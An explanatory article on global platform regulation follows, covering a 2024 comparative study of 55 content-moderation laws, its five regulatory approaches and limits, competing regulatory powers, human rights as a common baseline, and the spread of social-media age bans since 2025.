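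Afina's other model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which informs governments about the state of climate science. The UN has since created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the General Assembly's 2025 terms, it has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual summary report for the Global Dialogue. They may not prescribe policy, and their work excludes military uses.

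Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown. The AI panel's experts write their own report, so they may keep up better with a fast-moving subject. The panel could be most useful to countries with few AI researchers. But its job is to assess existing research, and it has no power to demand unpublished data from companies.

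## Can countries regulate online platforms without splitting the internet?

A state pursues digital sovereignty when it tries to control the data, services and infrastructure used in its territory. If many states do this separately, they can fragment the internet into national or regional spaces with conflicting rules. Tanzanian law, for example, forbids ridiculing the country or its flag, which is legal in much of the world. If a social network hides a cartoon mocking the flag from Tanzanian users only, they see a different internet from everyone else. If it deletes the cartoon everywhere, Tanzania's rule also limits what people elsewhere can see, though they have no say in Tanzanian law.

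In their January 2024 paper, Afina and colleagues, including Buchser, tried to measure how far countries' laws on online platforms had diverged. They thought full alignment was unlikely and expected more fragmentation unless governments found new ways to cooperate.

### How the authors compared 55 laws

The researchers started with 137 laws and proposals from 95 jurisdictions and kept the 55 that set rules for how platforms moderate content as of October 2022. They dropped 11 because they could not find a usable text or translation, and another 21 because those texts did little more than shield platforms from liability for users' posts. One of the 21 was Section 230, which gives platforms this protection in the United States, and the final list contains no American law. Of the 55 texts, 35 were in force, 11 were bills and nine were drafts.

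The researchers answered 29 yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it imposes fines or requires an appeals process. They then compared the texts in pairs using the Jaccard score, which is the number of features both texts have divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, if two laws have six features each and share four, they have eight different features between them, so the score is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. The answers for these two laws match on 25 of the 29 questions, but 21 of those matches are for features that neither law has. The Jaccard score ignores these, which is sensible because leaving out many of the same things does not make two short laws alike.

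Software then mapped the texts, placing similar ones close together. The researchers used this map and advice from experts to describe five approaches. These categories therefore depend partly on judgement, and the researchers offer them as a starting point for discussion. Some texts belong to several categories, and about a third belong to none.

| Feature | Share of the 55 texts |
| --- | --- |
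| Platforms must remove prohibited content once notified | 76% |
| Fines | 71% |
| Restriction or blocking of the platform | 51% |
| Duties to deal with content that is legal | 51% |
| Multistakeholder approach to platform governance | 33% |
| Independent enforcer | 29% |
| Prison for platform employees | 22% |
| Human rights risk assessments | 20% |
| Independent audits | 16% |

In numbers of laws, about 39 texts impose fines, 12 provide for prison and 11 require human rights risk assessments.

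### The five approaches

Ten texts fall under "strict custody", meaning that employees can go to prison if their company fails to moderate content as the law requires. In Mali, local staff risk up to two years in prison. A manager facing prison will probably delete anything doubtful, including lawful posts, and none of the ten texts requires platforms to offer an appeal.

Nine texts rely on an independent regulator that may not restrict free expression too much. Most come from liberal democracies. Ireland's bill, for example, let platforms notify the regulator if they thought a rule infringed users' freedom of expression excessively. In discussing this group, the 2024 paper cites the April 2021 comment on anticipatory governance, and its footnote gives the comment's missing byline as M. Buchser and H. Moynihan. Since Buchser also co-wrote the 2024 paper, the footnote is good evidence that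 Buchser co-wrote the comment.

The largest group, with 17 texts, gives users rights and tools, such as complaints procedures and published terms of service. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content. Governments using this approach set goals and largely let companies decide how to meet them. The authors warned that the biggest platforms could end up setting best practice at a level that smaller competitors can't afford.

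Five texts require platforms to search for prohibited content instead of waiting for a report. In Belarus this content includes "obscene words and expressions". Automated filters handle such vague categories badly, so they are likely to remove lawful speech too.

The last five texts combine rules on content with data localisation, a requirement to store data inside the country. Turkey imposes this on social networks, so its police can seek a user's data without help from a foreign government, and the company finds it harder to refuse. The cost of local storage may also drive smaller services out of the market.

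Countries with low scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, tended to have stricter laws. But the group names can mislead. New Zealand, which scored 99 out of 100 in 2021, is in the strict custody group with Syria, which scored 1. New Zealand is there because a person who hosts content and defies a court order to remove it could in theory go to prison. Russia's information law appears under user rights, as well as under monitoring and data localisation, because it contains enough complaint and transparency procedures, although it provides no independent regulator to enforce them.

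### How far the figures go

The researchers found that about 18 of the 55 laws require a multistakeholder approach to platform governance. This figure matters most for inclusive governance, but its interpretation is the least secure. The researchers treat the other two-thirds as lacking multistakeholder participation "in regulatory consultation". However, a ministry can consult widely on a law that gives outsiders no continuing role, or draft a law in private that requires consultation later. The researchers would have needed consultation records or interviews to find out who had a say in the drafting. Their figure supports the narrower claim that most of these laws don't guarantee companies, campaigners and experts a part in governing platforms.

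The percentages also mix laws with proposals. Twenty of the 55 texts were not in force, yet the authors write that one in five of the regulations "in place" requires human rights assessments. They count ten texts under strict custody but list eleven, four of which were bills or drafts. Because they studied only the wording, a prison clause that prosecutors have never used counts as much as one they use regularly.

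The authors acknowledge most of these limits and add that their questions reflect more expertise in freedom of expression than in children's rights. The data is also old. *Online Safety Regulations Around the World* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes an unprecedented wave of legislation in major economies in the two years before 2025.

The acknowledgements thank Meta for supporting the project. Meta has an interest in consistent laws because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many, so its support is relevant to the recommendations for closer alignment. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and others can repeat the coding because the questions and list of laws are published.

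### Why no model was winning

The authors expected four centres of power to influence other countries' rules, and thought none of them was sure to prevail.

The EU was the most influential lawmaker. Companies often change their products worldwide to comply with EU law instead of building a separate European version, which is part of what observers call the Brussels effect. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that Facebook would extend changes made for the EU's data protection law to the rest of the world. But the authors doubted that the EU enforced its laws firmly enough, and pointed out that a single country can't easily copy the Digital Services Act because the European Commission supervises the largest platforms for the whole bloc.

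China's system at home is hard to copy too. It depends on large domestic companies, the exclusion of most Western competitors and enormous resources for monitoring. Abroad, China has the advantage that it can offer developing countries a "full stack", a complete package of digital technologies, infrastructure and technical standards. A government that wants to put its services online quickly can use such a package immediately, whereas a European law doesn't supply any technology. Replacing the supplier's standards later may be expensive.

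The UK's debate centred on harm to individual users, and ministers relied increasingly on criminal law. After Brexit, British politicians also wanted to differ from the EU. The authors thought some other countries might follow Ofcom's early guidance, but that most of the region would follow the EU.

The United States had no single position. California passed a law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation, while Florida tried to limit how much they could moderate. American companies still set the working rules for much of the world through their products, and they spent a reported $55 million lobbying the federal government in 2021.

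The authors thought only China had both the will and the means to build a separate internet. They expected the rest of the world to become a "Venn diagram" of overlapping national internets, which governments would control crudely, mainly by blocking websites. Business interests limit even this kind of control. In 2014 India restricted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but quickly backed down after its technology industry protested.

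This forecast relies more on political analysis than on the 55 laws. A single survey from October 2022 can show that the laws differ, but not whether they were becoming more or less similar. Showing that would require a second survey with the same questions.

### Human rights as a common base

The authors prefer to start from international human rights law, which already binds most states. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may limit speech only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as public health, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

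To restrict a false rumour about a vaccine, the law would have to define which health claims it covers, and a regulator would have to consider whether a warning label or a lower ranking would be enough before requiring deletion. The person who posted the rumour would need a way to challenge the decision. Belarus's rule on obscene expressions would probably fail the first part of the test because it is so vague. The authors apply the test strictly. They consider it inconsistent with human rights law to impose duties to search for content, even when the target is terrorism or child sexual abuse, though child-protection campaigners may well disagree.

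They acknowledge that this approach has limits. The treaties bind states, and apply to companies mostly through national laws. Governments and platforms that invoke rights tend to prioritize free expression over other rights, such as privacy. American politicians cite their own constitution instead of international treaties. China has proposed human rights audits for platforms while keeping a system that the authors judge non-compliant.

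The Covenant also accepts public order and morals as legitimate aims for restricting rights, so governments that agree on its wording can still disagree about what those aims justify. Human rights law is therefore more useful for identifying badly drafted or excessive rules than for getting countries to adopt the same ones.

### The recommendations

Afina and colleagues made four sets of recommendations:

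- Regulators should agree on a shared vocabulary, state the values behind their rules, and exchange information and technical expertise through international networks. They should also cooperate on designing and carrying out regulation, as far as national law allows.
- Governments should test platform laws against human rights treaties, write them clearly and provide for review of mistakes. They should regulate companies' systems more than individual posts, and allow measures short of deletion.
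- Governments should protect the neutrality of the bodies that set internet standards and build up the expertise to take part in them. The authors suggested seconding industry staff and funding civil society groups to attend. They thought China understood better than other major powers that working inside these bodies strengthens a state's control.
- Countries with similar needs should pay jointly for software and set up technology funds outside the American-centred investment market. They could also share modular codes of practice, which each country would fit into its own law.

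The paper gives no costs or timetable for any of this, though joint software would probably be the most expensive item. The vocabulary was the easiest place to start, and regulators have made some progress on it. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Regulatory Index* (2025) compares its members' systems and sets out key terms. Nine regulators produced it, none of them from Latin America. Five are from Europe (France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the UK), and the others are from Australia, Fiji, South Korea and South Africa.

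The Global Online Safety Regulators Network now has representation from six continents and a strategy for 2025–27, according to its *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The European Commission also has an arrangement with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, covering risk assessments, algorithms and the protection of minors. In Tech Policy Press' *From Local Laws to Global Standards*, a Commission spokesperson presented it as a way towards global consistency, but each side still enforces its own laws.

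### Who makes the rules and who takes them

Jacqueline Rowe, one of Buchser's five co-authors, later examined how EU, British and Australian laws influence platform regulation in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. *Globalising Platform Regulation* (Rowe, 2025) compares which services each country regulates, when platforms are liable, what other duties they have, who enforces the rules and how the law treats human rights.

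Rowe found both convergence and divergence, as governments adapted foreign models to their own circumstances. This fits the 2024 conclusion that no single model was winning, and also shows that richer countries strongly influence poorer ones. But Rowe set out to trace the influence of three models, so the study is less suited to showing what these governments took from China or devised themselves.

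Platform rules can have different effects when another country adopts them. Capacity4dev's *Globalising Platform Regulation*, a summary of the study on a European Commission website, warns that they could lead to over-censorship and the suppression of dissent if governments don't adapt them to local conditions. Morocco is a possible example. Morocco World News reported that the government planned a platform law that would draw heavily on the EU's Digital Services Act. The law would let the broadcasting regulator order platforms to remove content, including misinformation. The EU's Act does not itself make misinformation illegal, so a law modelled on it could still give officials more control over speech than the EU's does.

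Nigeria's Code of Practice takes its method from Europe. Obia (2025) explains in *Digital policy and Nigeria's platform code of practice* that the Code places duties on platforms, whereas earlier Nigerian rules targeted users directly. The results have been limited. Paradigm Initiative criticised the Code in its *Analysis of the Enforcement of Nigeria's Code of Practice* (2025) for not defining terms such as "harmful" content. The first compliance report gave total removals without the breakdown needed to judge them. In the 2024 survey, a duty to report counts as a "yes" regardless of how little the reports contain.

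Critics of copying EU law disagree about what is wrong with it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" that raises costs and holds back local firms. The DSA Human Rights Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, worries that governments could abuse the Act's ambiguous provisions where the rule of law is weak. The Moroccan and Nigerian cases support the second concern more than the first. Rowe's finding that governments adapt the rules they borrow is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Brussels forces those rules on them.

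A poorer country that copies a European law does not gain the EU's resources or its leverage over platforms. *Platform Transparency Under the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, points to the shortage of resources. In a discussion published by the Social Science Research Council, one speaker said that platforms put European rules first because Europe is such an important market.

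### Age limits since 2025

Australia, which was not among the four centres of power in the 2024 paper, began the most visible recent change in platform law when it banned children under 16 from social media in December 2025. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had introduced or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*.

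The idea of a minimum age for social media has spread across very different political systems. Britain announced plans for an under-16 ban in June 2026 (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates chose a limit of 15 the same month, which Tusing compared with other countries' rules in *UAE bans social media for under-15s* (2026). The European Parliament had already called for a minimum age of 16 without parental consent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup November 2025* (2025). The 2024 survey had 29 questions, none of them about age limits, so repeating it would miss this trend.

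AEI's *The Canberra Effect* describes regulation spreading from Australia like a contagion, but notes that American states have mostly stopped short of universal bans. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, found that governments generally prefer requiring safer design to imposing a full ban. Brazil's law of March 2026, for example, makes platforms verify ages and link the accounts of under-16s to their parents'. A 15-year-old can therefore use a social network with a linked account in São Paulo but not in Sydney, so the company has to know the user's age and country to apply the right rule.
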